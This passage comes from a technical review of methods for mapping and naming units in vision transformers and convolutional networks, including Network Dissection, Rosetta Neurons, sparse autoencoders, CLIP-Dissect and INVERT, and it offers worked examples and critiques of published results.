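Three other papers from 2026 look for a common cause. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that networks take a shortcut by using irrelevant background patches to represent the whole image, because attention is global and the training signal is coarse. Reducing the influence of those patches on the class token improved results on 12 benchmarks. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) hypothesizes that training on whole-image objectives spreads class information over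 patch tokens in a locally inconsistent way. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) attributes the problem to most networks processing class and patch tokens identically, and reports better local features when the two are processed separately.

These accounts are fairly consistent: in each, training a network to give whole-image answers does little to keep its patch tokens local. This would also explain why pooling weakens localisation. But the accounts don't imply that one should simply dissect the earliest blocks, where tokens are tied to their patches but don't yet contain much worth naming. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* found that shallow layers lined up better with the foreground but did substantially worse at segmentation.

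### Which maps to trust, and how to check one

The fourth premise is false as a general statement about transformers. Many of their units have maps whose positions match positions in the image, but how far to trust a map depends on the network and the block.

| Units | Trust in their maps |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier with class token, feed-forward units, blocks 1–11 | good |
| The same network, block 12 | poor; maps are nearly flat |
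| Transformer trained with global average pooling, late blocks | doubtful |
| OpenCLIP-B/16 after block 6, DINOv2-g after about block 15 | fair; leave out outlier tokens or move them to an added token |
| DINOv2 with registers | good for tokens; single units need checking |
| Very large networks after long training without a remedy | poor in late blocks |
| Swin and PVT, last stages | open |

For a network that isn't in the table, four checks cover the known failures, and none of them requires retraining.

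1. Plot the norms of the patch tokens in the chosen block for a few thousand images. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that two separate humps go with clear artifacts, a long tail with milder noise, and a single narrow hump with clean maps. It is better to read the cut-off from the plot than to fix a percentage. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), for instance, treats the top 2.37% of tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2 as outliers, but every network has a top 2.37%, including those without any outliers. Units that are active mainly on real outliers are probably register neurons and shouldn't get a concept name.

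2. Check that the unit's map isn't flat. If $a_k(x,p)$ is the value of unit $k$ at position $p$ in image $x$, the share of its variance that lies within images is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p\, a_k(x,p)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x,p}\, a_k(x,p)}$$

A value near 0 means the unit's activation is almost the same everywhere in an image, as with the shopping-cart unit. Such a unit may still detect something, but its map contains no more information than a single number per image.

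3. Black out some of the active patches and see where the values fall. They should drop at those positions and stay roughly the same at the others. Replacing the patches with pieces of another image would be a useful second version, since black squares are unlike anything in most training photographs.

4. Cut out and enlarge part of an image, as Weng and colleagues did, and compare the unit's map of the piece with the same region of its original map. A map that follows the content will keep its shape. One that depends on position in the frame, or on the image as a whole, will not.

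Convolutional layers can set the standard for passing these checks. Researchers already accept maps from VGG-16's conv5_3 and from the end of ResNet-152, even though these layers have large receptive fields. If a transformer block does as well as those layers on the last three checks, and its outliers have been dealt with, there is no spatial reason to exclude it from dissection.

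## Maps of units and concepts computed from patch tokens

The method needs only a few changes to dissect a transformer block that passes these checks, because any grid of unit values can be turned into a mask and compared with the labels.

### From 196 values to a mask

Take unit $k$ in a feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16. Number its 196 patch-token values for image $x$ from left to right and top to bottom, and call them $a_k(x,t)$. Its activation map is this list cut into rows of 14:

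$$A_k(x)_{r,c} = a_k\big(x,\; 14(r-1)+c\big), \qquad r,c = 1,\dots,14$$

The remaining steps are the same as for a convolutional unit, with each value placed at the centre of its patch. Since 0.5% of the values pass the threshold, a unit's mask covers about one of an image's 196 patches on average (0.5% of 196 is 0.98). It will cover several patches in some images and none in most.

The first decision is whether to use the hidden feed-forward units or the numbers in the token vector, which lie on the same grid. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden feed-forward units, and in Ghiasi and colleagues' masking test such units had usable maps in every block but the last. A non-linear function also acts separately on each hidden unit, but not on the 768 numbers in the token vector. Godfrey and colleagues think this function makes single units special.

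In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) map single token coordinates from the output of a vision encoder. Each map visibly reproduces the whole picture, so the coordinates have good spatial correspondence with the image but are not selective for any concept. They also found that swapping red and blue in an image corresponds to multiplying every token by the same orthogonal matrix. Colour therefore seems to lie along directions that combine many coordinates.

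When a map is made by thresholding a hidden unit's values, it hardly matters whether they are read before or after the unit's non-linear function, usually GELU. GELU preserves the order of positive values, so any patches selected by a positive threshold before it can also be selected by one after it. The choice does matter for methods that use the whole range of values. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which compares maps from different networks, uses the values after the function because they gave more distinct maps.

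The second decision is which tokens to leave out. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) removes class and register tokens before building its maps. Dissection has to remove them before setting the threshold. Class tokens make up one in 197 tokens, or 0.51%, which is almost exactly the share of values above the threshold. If a unit were most active on the class token of every image, keeping those tokens in the pool would leave its mask empty.

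Outlier patch tokens need separate treatment. Allakhverdov and colleagues scale each token vector to length 1, which removes unusually large norms but also any information in the length. This doesn't help with hidden feed-forward units, because a standard vision transformer already normalises each token before its feed-forward layer. For those units, it is better to drop the outlier positions from both the pool and the score.

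### Small concepts on a coarse grid

A patch of 16 × 16 pixels covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel image, and a mask made of whole patches can't follow the outline of anything smaller. How much this lowers the IoU depends on where the object lies relative to the patch grid. The table lists the best IoU that any set of whole patches can reach for a square object, ignoring the smoothing from interpolation.

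| Width of the object | Lined up with the grid | Shifted by half a patch both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 16 pixels | 1 | 0.25 |
| 32 pixels | 1 | 0.50 |
| 64 pixels | 1 | 0.68 |

Even the lowest of these scores is above the cut-off of 0.04, so a unit can still count as a detector for a small concept. The greater risk is that the unit gets the wrong label. Suppose a unit responds to eyes, and its mask is the one patch that contains an 8-pixel eye. If the animal's head fills that patch and two others, the unit scores 0.25 for "eye" and 0.33 for "head", so the program labels it a head detector.

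The units themselves can also depend on the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners when they lie well within a patch, but stays inactive when they are split across several patches. Early convolutional filters have less of this problem because they move across the image in much smaller steps.

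However, a coarse grid is no reason to exclude transformers, since VGG-16's last convolutional layer also has a 14 × 14 grid and ResNet-152's has only a 7 × 7 grid. A larger input gives a finer grid in both kinds of network. For example, the SigLIP encoders that Allakhverdov and colleagues studied have a 14 × 14 grid for 224-pixel images and a 32 × 32 grid for 512-pixel images.

### Work that comes close to dissection

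No published study seems to have applied the full Network Dissection method to a transformer, with concept masks and an IoU score for each unit. Several studies carry out most of the steps. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which looks for groups of connected units that represent a concept, enlarges a unit's map, blurs it, thresholds it into a binary mask and crops the image to the largest active region. It applies its method to ViT, Swin and CLIP as well as to convolutional networks. But it uses the masks to display units and doesn't score them against labelled regions.

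MILAN (2022) writes free-text descriptions of units instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. According to *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), it describes a unit's most active regions, so, like Network Dissection, it depends on a map that corresponds spatially to the image. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) have named transformer units without using maps.

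### Units matched across architectures

*Rosetta Neurons* replaces the concept masks with maps from another network. An image generator produces 1,600 pictures, and a second network processes them. The program then enlarges the smaller of two units' maps to the size of the larger and computes their correlation over all images $i$ and positions $p$:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p} \frac{\big(a_u(i,p)-\mu_u\big)\big(a_v(i,p)-\mu_v\big)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}$$

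Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation over the $N$ pairs of image and position. The program keeps a pair of units if each is among the other's five best matches. To find concepts shared by many networks, it keeps only the generator's units that have a match in all of them, then groups near-duplicates.

The networks included three ResNets and two vision transformers, DINO-ViT and MAE. Without any labeling, around 50 concepts typically emerged for each dataset, including heads, hands, a fish, contours and shading. Some would not appear in a list like Broden's. The generators are convolutional, and Bau and colleagues' door experiment showed that positions in such a generator's grid can correspond to places in the picture. If a transformer unit's map closely follows a generator unit's map, that is some evidence that its positions do too.

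The evidence is weaker than it looks. Two units can be mutual best matches even if their correlation is low, as long as each correlates less with the alternatives. The formula also mixes agreement about which images activate the units with agreement about where in the image they are active, so units that are active in the same images correlate even if they are active in different places.

Dravid and colleagues ran a control that addresses only part of this. They shuffled one network's values across the whole dataset, and the number of matches fell sharply, to roughly 20 to 100. So the matches come from shared responses to the images. But this shuffling moves values between images as well as within them, so it can't show how much of the agreement is about location. Shuffling only within each image would show this.

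They compared feed-forward units from OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio transformers with units from diffusion models, using 50,000 generated images, and counted only pairs in which each unit was the other's single best match. Their main result is that the number of matches grew as a power of the number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units would then have three to five times as many matched ones, so the matched share would fall to between a third and a half of what it was.

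The matched units are also easier to interpret than the others. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 each unit's top 20 images with its activation maps and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As OpenCLIP models grew, the share of "yes" answers rose for matched units and fell for the others. Dissecting a large transformer should therefore reveal more good detectors than dissecting a small one, but also many more units with no clear name.

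They also tested the judge, GPT-5.4, by showing it a unit's top 20 images and maps and having it predict which of ten new images would activate the unit. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is decent for a random sample of OpenCLIP units, but the predictions were about whole images, so the result doesn't show that the maps are accurate.

DINOv3 was the exception to the power law, as its number of matches didn't rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is its Gram anchoring, which doesn't favour individual units.

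*Rosetta Neurons* shows how matched maps can mislead. In a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, a unit in the generator StyleGAN-XL and its match in a DINO-trained ResNet were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both networks are convolutional, so this kind of error isn't limited to transformers.

### Class activation maps in pooled transformers

Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced for convolutional networks in 2015, needs no change at all for a transformer that averages its patch tokens. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, sets out the algebra. If $h_p$ is the final token at position $p$, and $\theta_c$ and $b_c$ are the classifier's weights and constant for class $c$, the class score is

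$$z_c = \theta_c^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} h_p\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\big(\theta_c^{\top} h_p + b_c\big)$$

The image's score for class $c$ is exactly the average of the scores that the classifier would give each token separately. These local scores, $\theta_c^{\top} h_p + b_c$, form a map for the class when laid out on the grid. An output with only one value per image can therefore be mapped using the layer below it, without further training.

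The equation shows where each part of the score enters the average, which may not be where the evidence lies in the image. If attention has already copied information about a dog into the background tokens, the map will be high there, and the equation will still hold. The equation also requires a linear classifier. When Karjauv replaced a ResNet-18's classifier with a small non-linear network, accuracy on whole images rose slightly, but accuracy on the grid cells showing the object fell from 52.8% to 16.3%.

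Karjauv tested these maps on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, taking the highest-scoring class in each cell as that cell's prediction. The test included a ViT-B/16 that normally predicts from its class token. Karjauv applied its classifier to the patch tokens instead.

| Network | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy in object cells | Images with the class in some object cell | Images with the class in some background cell | The same, with the object covered |
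|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 33.7% | 94.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 58.3% | 94.7% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 77.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 37.9% |
| ViT-B/16, class token | 75.7% | 72.7% | 90.8% | 86.2% | 24.4% |

Comparing object cells with background cells is a better test of whether a network localises than its score in object cells alone. ResNet-50 predicts the right class in at least one object cell in 94.3% of images, but in at least one background cell in only 34.5%. For the three networks with attention, the two figures differ by only about five points. These networks seem to do best in object cells, but this is not evidence that they localise, because a flat map, which copies the network's overall prediction into every cell, would score about as well there as the network does on whole images. For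 ViT-B/16 that would be 75.7%, slightly more than the 72.7% it reached.

The background figures exaggerate the problem, because an image counts even if only one background cell is wrong. If 100 of ViT-B/16's 196 cells were background and errors were independent, a 2% error rate per cell would produce the 86.2%. Real errors cluster, so the true rate is probably higher, but Karjauv doesn't report it. Covering the object cut the figure to 24.4%, which confirms that background tokens get much of their class information from the object. These results are all for the final tokens, where Ghiasi and colleagues had already found heavy mixing.

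A synthetic experiment gives better evidence that a pooled transformer can localise. Karjauv generated pictures with three to five different symbols and labelled each picture with only one of them, chosen at random. A map that was the same in every cell would be right in just over a quarter of the object cells. A small transformer trained this way was right in 63% of them, and a ResNet-18 in 94%. But the transformer's accuracy fell to 35.5% on the validation images after further training, much as DINOv3's patch features got worse over a long training run.

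Training also matters more than architecture in Karjauv's tests on frozen networks. Classifiers trained on averaged features from photographs of everyday scenes were 16.1% accurate in object cells for a DINO ViT-B/16 and 77.9% accurate for a DINOv3 ViT-B/16.

### Directions instead of units

The methods so far assume that single units are the right things to map. A sparse autoencoder drops this assumption and learns a new set of directions for a layer, chosen so that only a few are needed to describe any one token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common version:

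$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is a token vector, and $z$ holds the strengths of the learned directions, which are called features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Each feature has one strength per token, so it has a 14 × 14 map, as a unit does, and one could dissect it the same way.

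The usual threshold, the top 0.5% of values, could be too loose for an autoencoder's features, though. If an autoencoder had 12,288 features and kept 32 per token, the average feature would be active on only 0.26% of patches, so the top 0.5% would include patches where the feature is exactly zero. It would make more sense for the mask to include every patch where the feature is non-zero.

The researchers trained autoencoders on the layers of a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. They found features much easier to interpret when they displayed the most active patch along with the most active images. Many early features that looked meaningless at the level of whole images responded to simple patterns within a patch. Later layers had features for parts and objects, such as one in layer 5 for the foreheads of various animals.

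To compare features with raw neurons, they rated 640 displays per layer without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found features more interpretable in every layer. The paper also tested how much of a network's class score a small set of features or neurons could reproduce, averaged over sets of different sizes:

| Network | Neurons | Features | Random features |
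|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

This is good evidence that learned directions describe these networks better than the coordinates they replace. But the neurons in this comparison appear to be coordinates of the token vector, and there was little reason to expect those to be meaningful, so the result doesn't count against dissecting feed-forward units. Comparing the learned directions with the hidden feed-forward units would be fairer.

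The scores in the table don't test the maps either, since the researchers averaged each feature over all tokens before computing them. The evidence for the maps is the displays themselves, and some of these show features that respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows there. This problem is familiar from units, so features need the same checks.

### A decomposition that failed on a transformer

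The strongest evidence against concept maps from patch tokens comes from Akash and colleagues. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, explains a frozen classifier through concepts named by short phrases, such as "pointy ears". A language model proposes 25 phrases for each class. To locate a phrase in an image, the method draws a small red circle at each grid position in turn and uses CLIP to measure how well each version of the image matches the phrase. The scores form a table $S$ with a row for every position in every image and a column for every phrase.

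The method then looks for a direction in the classifier's own features to go with each phrase. If $\bar{A}$ holds the feature vectors at all positions, it solves

$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \bar{A} - S W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

For a new image, it keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative strengths $\hat{S}$ that best reproduce the image's features. The column of $\hat{S}$ for "pointy ears", laid out on the grid, is the map of that concept. CLIP supplies the initial locations, but the final map depends on the classifier's features.

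Akash and colleagues used three scores. Accuracy is how often the classifier makes the same prediction from the reconstructed features as from the original ones. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are put back, and deletion measures how much it worsens as they are removed.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
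| ResNet-50, scenes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The method worked well on the ResNets. The map for "maple neck", for example, covered the neck of the guitar in one photograph after another. For ViT-B/16, the maps were computed from the patch tokens before the last block, on the same 500 classes, and they were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, the one for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile, and two concepts for bears were active across the entire frame. The maps were better for a few concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana.

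Akash and colleagues conclude that spatial concept decomposition doesn't readily transfer to transformers because patch tokens lack the consistent geometry of a convolutional map, attention mixes information from the whole image, and the prediction goes through the class token. They say transformers need a version designed for them.

They also point out that the deletion score isn't comparable with the others. They kept the class token from the original pass, and by that stage it already carries much of the information for the prediction, so removing concepts from the patch tokens changes little, however good the concepts are.

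This caveat also applies to the other two scores. If the prediction survives when concepts are removed from the patch tokens, it would probably also survive a poor reconstruction of those tokens. Almost any reconstruction would then be expected to produce the accuracy and insertion of 0.98, so these scores are weak evidence that this reconstruction is good. The preserved class token alone could explain all three scores.

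The remaining evidence is the maps for four classes, which the team judged by eye. The failures for "cold blooded" and "hunting stance" aren't informative, because neither concept has a particular location in a photograph. But ears do have a location, and the map for "large ears" is plainly wrong.

Attention may be the cause, but so may the method's requirement that both $\hat{S}$ and $W$ be non-negative, which means it can only produce non-negative features. This suits a ResNet, whose last function sets negative values to zero. A transformer's tokens often have negative coordinates, which the method can't reproduce. It may instead fit coordinates that are positive nearly everywhere, which would result in diffuse maps.

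The ConvNeXt result fits this explanation, because that network also lacks such a function at the end of its blocks. It had the lowest deletion score of the convolutional networks, and its maps mostly fell on the edges of the lesions and the skin around them. But the images were of a different kind, and the competing methods also scored low on them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation is correct.

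The result also comes from one network and one layer, and concerns directions fitted to a fixed list of phrases. So it doesn't contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' masking test, which used hidden units in the same type of network, or the autoencoder study, where the directions were learned from the data without such a list. It shows that a method built for convolutional features can fail on patch tokens even when two of its three scores look excellent.

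Two changes would make the test more informative. Using hidden feed-forward units instead of token coordinates would nearly remove the problem with negative values, since GELU never goes below about −0.17. Using a transformer that averages its patch tokens, like the small one Karjauv trained on ImageNet, would remove the bypass, because the prediction would then depend only on the patch tokens.

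## Naming units from their response to whole images

A unit without a usable activation map still responds more strongly to some images than to others, and several methods name units using only these differences. They summarize a unit's response to each image as one number, so they can be applied to convolutional channels, fully connected units and components of a class token.

### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, relies on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to turn pictures and words into vectors. A picture and a word that go together get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect needs a set of $N$ images, which don't need labels, and a list of $M$ words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. The method has three steps.

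1. **Compare every image with every word.** If CLIP turns image $x_i$ into the vector $I_i$ and word $t_m$ into $T_m$, the program stores $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$. The matrix $P$ has a row for each image and a column for each word, and it doesn't depend on the network under study.

2. **Record the unit's activity.** For each image, the program reduces the unit's activation map $A_k(x_i)$ to a summary value $g(A_k(x_i))$, normally the mean over all positions. The $N$ summary values form the vector $q_k$.

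3. **Choose the word.** The program compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$ and picks the most similar one.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the similarity measure. It found the right class name for 15.9% of a ResNet-50's output units with plain cosine similarity, and for 95.0% with soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI).

SoftWPMI first turns each row of $P$ into probabilities, $p(t_m \mid x_i) = e^{10 P_{i,m}} / \sum_{m'} e^{10 P_{i,m'}}$. It then gives each image a weight $s_k(i)$, the assumed probability that the image belongs to the set that represents unit $k$. The weight falls evenly from 0.998 for the unit's most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. The fit between unit $k$ and word $m$ is

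$$E_k(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Big[1 + s_k(i)\,\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big]$$

An image with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, and one with weight 1 contributes $p(t_m \mid x_i)$. The score compares this fit with the average over all units $C$ in the layer:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \log E_k(m) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} E_j(m)\Big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The second term penalises words that fit every unit's images, such as "photo".

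### An example with four images

Suppose a layer has two units, and the only candidate words are "kitchen" and "room".

| Image | Unit A, mean | Unit B, mean | $P$, kitchen | $P$, room | $p$(kitchen) | $p$(room) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a kitchen | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, a kitchen | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3, a bedroom | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
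| 4, an office | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

To keep the sums short, give weights only to each unit's top two images, 0.998 and 0.97. For unit A these are images 1 and 2:

$$E_A(\text{kitchen}) = 0.501 \times 0.396 = 0.199, \qquad E_A(\text{room}) = 0.501 \times 0.634 = 0.318$$

On fit alone, unit A would get the label "room", which fits its images with 0.318, compared with 0.199 for "kitchen". But "room" fits unit B's images even better, with 0.602, while "kitchen" fits them badly, with 0.056. The averages over the two units are 0.460 for "room" and 0.127 for "kitchen", so unit A scores $\log(0.318/0.460) = -0.37$ for "room" and $\log(0.199/0.127) = 0.44$ for "kitchen". Unit A therefore gets the label "kitchen", and unit B gets "room".

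A unit's label therefore depends on the other units in its layer. The unit's own values affect the label only through their order, because the weights come from ranks. Replacing a value of 3.1 with 300 would not change the label if the order stayed the same.

With 20,000 words instead of two, the weights also matter more than they seem to. Every $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is then tiny, so each factor is close to $1 - s_k(i)$, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the 100th. The same small rise in $p$ therefore causes a proportional change about 15 times larger in the top image's factor than in the 100th's. By this estimate, the ten most activating images account for about a third of the total influence on the label.

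### How well the labels fit hidden units

Nobody knows the right label for a hidden unit, so Oikarinen and Weng relied mostly on human judgement to assess the labels. They took 500 random units from two ResNets, 50 from each of five layers per network. Two evaluators saw the ten most activating images for each unit and said whether the label matched them. Counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average was 0.655. A "maybe" could mean that only three of the ten images fitted, so the average does not mean that 65.5% of labels were good, though it is sometimes read that way. Scores were highest in the first layer, at about 0.81, and lowest in a middle layer of the ResNet-18, at 0.41.

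In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 and random words an average of 2.61. That is a high score for random words, so the raters were either lenient or careless, and the gap of about one point is more informative than the labels' score alone.

Another test needed no raters. For each image, a program took the hidden unit that contributed most to a ResNet-50's prediction and guessed the class whose name was closest to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images when the unit labels came from CLIP-Dissect and 3.4% when they came from Network Dissection. Both figures are low, partly because the most important unit needn't have the same meaning as the class, but the comparison is fair to both methods.

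The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

### INVERT

CLIP-Dissect replaces human labels with another network's opinion. Bykov and colleagues kept the human labels but dropped the requirement that they mark pixels. Their method, INVERT, needs to know only which images contain a concept. It scores a concept by AUC, here the share of image pairs in which the unit responds more strongly to the image with the concept than to the one without it:

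$$\mathrm{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,c(x)=0}\;\sum_{y:\,c(y)=1} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) < f(y)\big]}{\#\{x : c(x)=0\}\;\cdot\;\#\{y : c(y)=1\}}$$

Here $f$ is the unit's summary value, by default the mean over positions, and $c(x)$ is 1 if image $x$ contains the concept. In the example above, unit A's summary value is higher for both kitchens than for either of the other rooms, so "kitchen" gets an AUC of 1. If images 1 and 3 also showed a window, the image with the window would have the higher value in three of the four pairs of one image with a window and one without, so "window" would get an AUC of 0.75.

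INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the best combination of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a combination that covered at least 1%, INVERT returned a broader description of vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

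INVERT reports a p-value for each label, on the grounds that the small IoU scores in Network Dissection could be due to chance. But each label is the best match among many concepts (1,473 in the main dataset), so a low p-value is much weaker evidence than it would be for a single concept chosen in advance. For a unit that responds at random, the AUC of a concept with 50 images has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest AUC among 1,473 such concepts would be roughly 0.64. INVERT's labels for ImageNet networks often score around 0.9, so chance isn't a plausible explanation for them. Chance could explain labels for rare concepts in smaller datasets, because with ten images per concept, the highest AUC among 1,000 concepts would be about 0.8.

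### Network Dissection on units without a map

Both teams also tested their methods on output units, whose correct label is the class name, and ran Network Dissection on the same units for comparison. In an ordinary classifier these units are fully connected, so according to the mammogram paper it shouldn't have been possible to run Network Dissection on them.

| Network | Output units have a map | Concept labels | Network Dissection | Whole-image method |
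|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, segmentation | yes | pixel masks | 95.1% | INVERT, 98.8% |
| FCN, segmentation | yes | pixel masks | 95.2% | INVERT, 95.2% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | no | scenes | 43.8% | CLIP-Dissect, 58.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | no | boxes around objects | 19.2% | INVERT, 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | no | boxes around objects | 19.7% | INVERT, 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | no | boxes around objects | 19.1% | INVERT, 86.9% |

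The exact Places365 figures are 43.82% (117 units) and 58.05% (155 units), and they cover the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and list of concepts, but only Network Dissection used Broden's labels.

Neither team explains how it got a mask from a single number. The simplest method is to copy the number to every pixel, which gives the constant map discussed earlier. The teams could also have used class activation maps. The *CLIP-Dissect* code repository includes Network Dissection results for the final layers of two ResNets, but these don't show which method the team used.

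A constant map would explain much of the pattern in the table. Bykov and colleagues used 20,000 ImageNet images, or about 20 per class. The standard threshold keeps the top 0.5%, which is 100 images, so even a perfect unit's mask consists mostly of images from other classes. If all 20 images of the right class are in the mask and their objects fill half the frame, the IoU is $20 \times 0.5 / 100 = 0.10$. A similar class with only 13 of its 20 images in the mask, but with objects that fill 90% of the frame, scores $11.7 / 106.3 = 0.11$, so the unit gets the wrong name. Scene labels cover the whole image, so object size can't cause this error, and the method did better on Places365. A threshold of 0.1%, which keeps 20 images, would have been fairer for ImageNet.

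Network Dissection is not strictly limited to convolutional layers, since two teams ran it on fully connected units. It does seem to work less well on units without activation maps. Its accuracy was about 95% on units with maps and 19 to 44% on units without them, although the networks and tasks also differed. Even 19% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but the whole-image methods did better every time on units without maps.

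Output units are an easy case, though, because unlike hidden units, each is trained to respond to one nameable class.

### What a single number leaves out

Two different maps can have the same mean. If a unit has a value of 10 on 4 of 196 patches and 0 elsewhere, its mean is $40/196 = 0.204$. A unit with 0.204 on every patch has the same mean. The first unit may be responding to a small object, while the second has a flat map, like that of the shopping-cart unit in the last block of Ghiasi and colleagues' transformer.

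| Values on the 196 patches | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on 4 patches, 0 elsewhere | 0.204 | 10 |
| 0.204 on every patch | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 1 on 60 patches, 0 elsewhere | 0.306 | 1 |
| 10 on one outlier token, 0 elsewhere | 0.051 | 10 |

The choice of summary value can change a unit's label because it changes which images rank highest. Suppose the rows are the same unit's responses to four images. The mean ranks the third image first because it has a large area of weak activity. The maximum ranks the first image above the third, which is better if the unit detects something small, such as an eye. But in a transformer, the maximum can come from an outlier token. One could drop those tokens first, or average the ten highest values instead.

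Bykov and colleagues used the maximum for the segmentation networks, and Oikarinen and Weng used it when they compared their labels for early ResNet-152 units with human descriptions. Neither team compared the two summaries systematically.

The *CLIP-Dissect* code averages a unit's values over positions only in convolutional layers. When a layer outputs a sequence of tokens, as in a transformer, the code takes the unit's value on the first token, the class token, and ignores the patches. The paper's transformer results therefore seem to describe the class token. They cover units near the end of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and the paper shows only the most interpretable ones. Many of these responded to places such as kitchens and highways, even though the network was trained on object labels.

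Using the class token is reasonable in the last block, where only the unit's value on that token affects the prediction and dissection misses it. But the label doesn't describe the unit's activity on the patches, which could be quite different.

### Labels across the layers of vision transformers

The largest application to transformers is *From Colors to Classes*, by Teresa Dorszewski and colleagues. They labelled units in four networks with the same 12-block architecture but different training: a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, DINOv2, CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. They labelled the 768 outputs of each block's feed-forward part, not its 3,072 hidden units, for a total of 9,216 units per network. They used 113,305 images from ImageNet and Broden and the usual list of 20,000 words.

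Many units have no clear meaning, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels with a high enough SoftWPMI score. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a fixed cut-off of 0.16, the lowest at which the remaining labels averaged 0.75 in their human ratings. Dorszewski's team instead used each layer's mean score, because scores depend on the images and words used. The cut-offs averaged 0.21 for DINOv2 and 0.17 for the other three models, and left between 309 and 331 units per layer, a little over 40%.

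The remaining labels contained 1,450 different words, which the team sorted into categories with the help of two chatbots. In the first block, colours were the largest category in all four networks. In the ImageNet-21k classifier, for example, 19 first-block units had the label "green". Colours almost disappeared by the last block. Textures and materials were common in early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants dominated later ones. The number of different labels per block started below 100 and roughly doubled. A ResNet-50 showed much the same progression.

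The labels varied somewhat with the training method. Almost half the labelled units in MAE's middle blocks were named for textures or materials. About a quarter of those in CLIP's late blocks were named for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

The team also fine-tuned three of the transformers to recognise 200 species of birds or to distinguish eight types of blood cells. Fine-tuning on either task reduced the number of different labels in late blocks. After training on blood cells, more units had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, activities or living things. After training on birds, colour labels became more common, but the category that includes birds grew only slightly on average. Most of that growth was in CLIP, while DINOv2 and the ImageNet-21k classifier, which were already good at animals,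 hardly changed.

The move from colours to objects is probably real, since the autoencoder study found a similar progression in features it displayed on individual patches. The exact shares are less certain, for three reasons.

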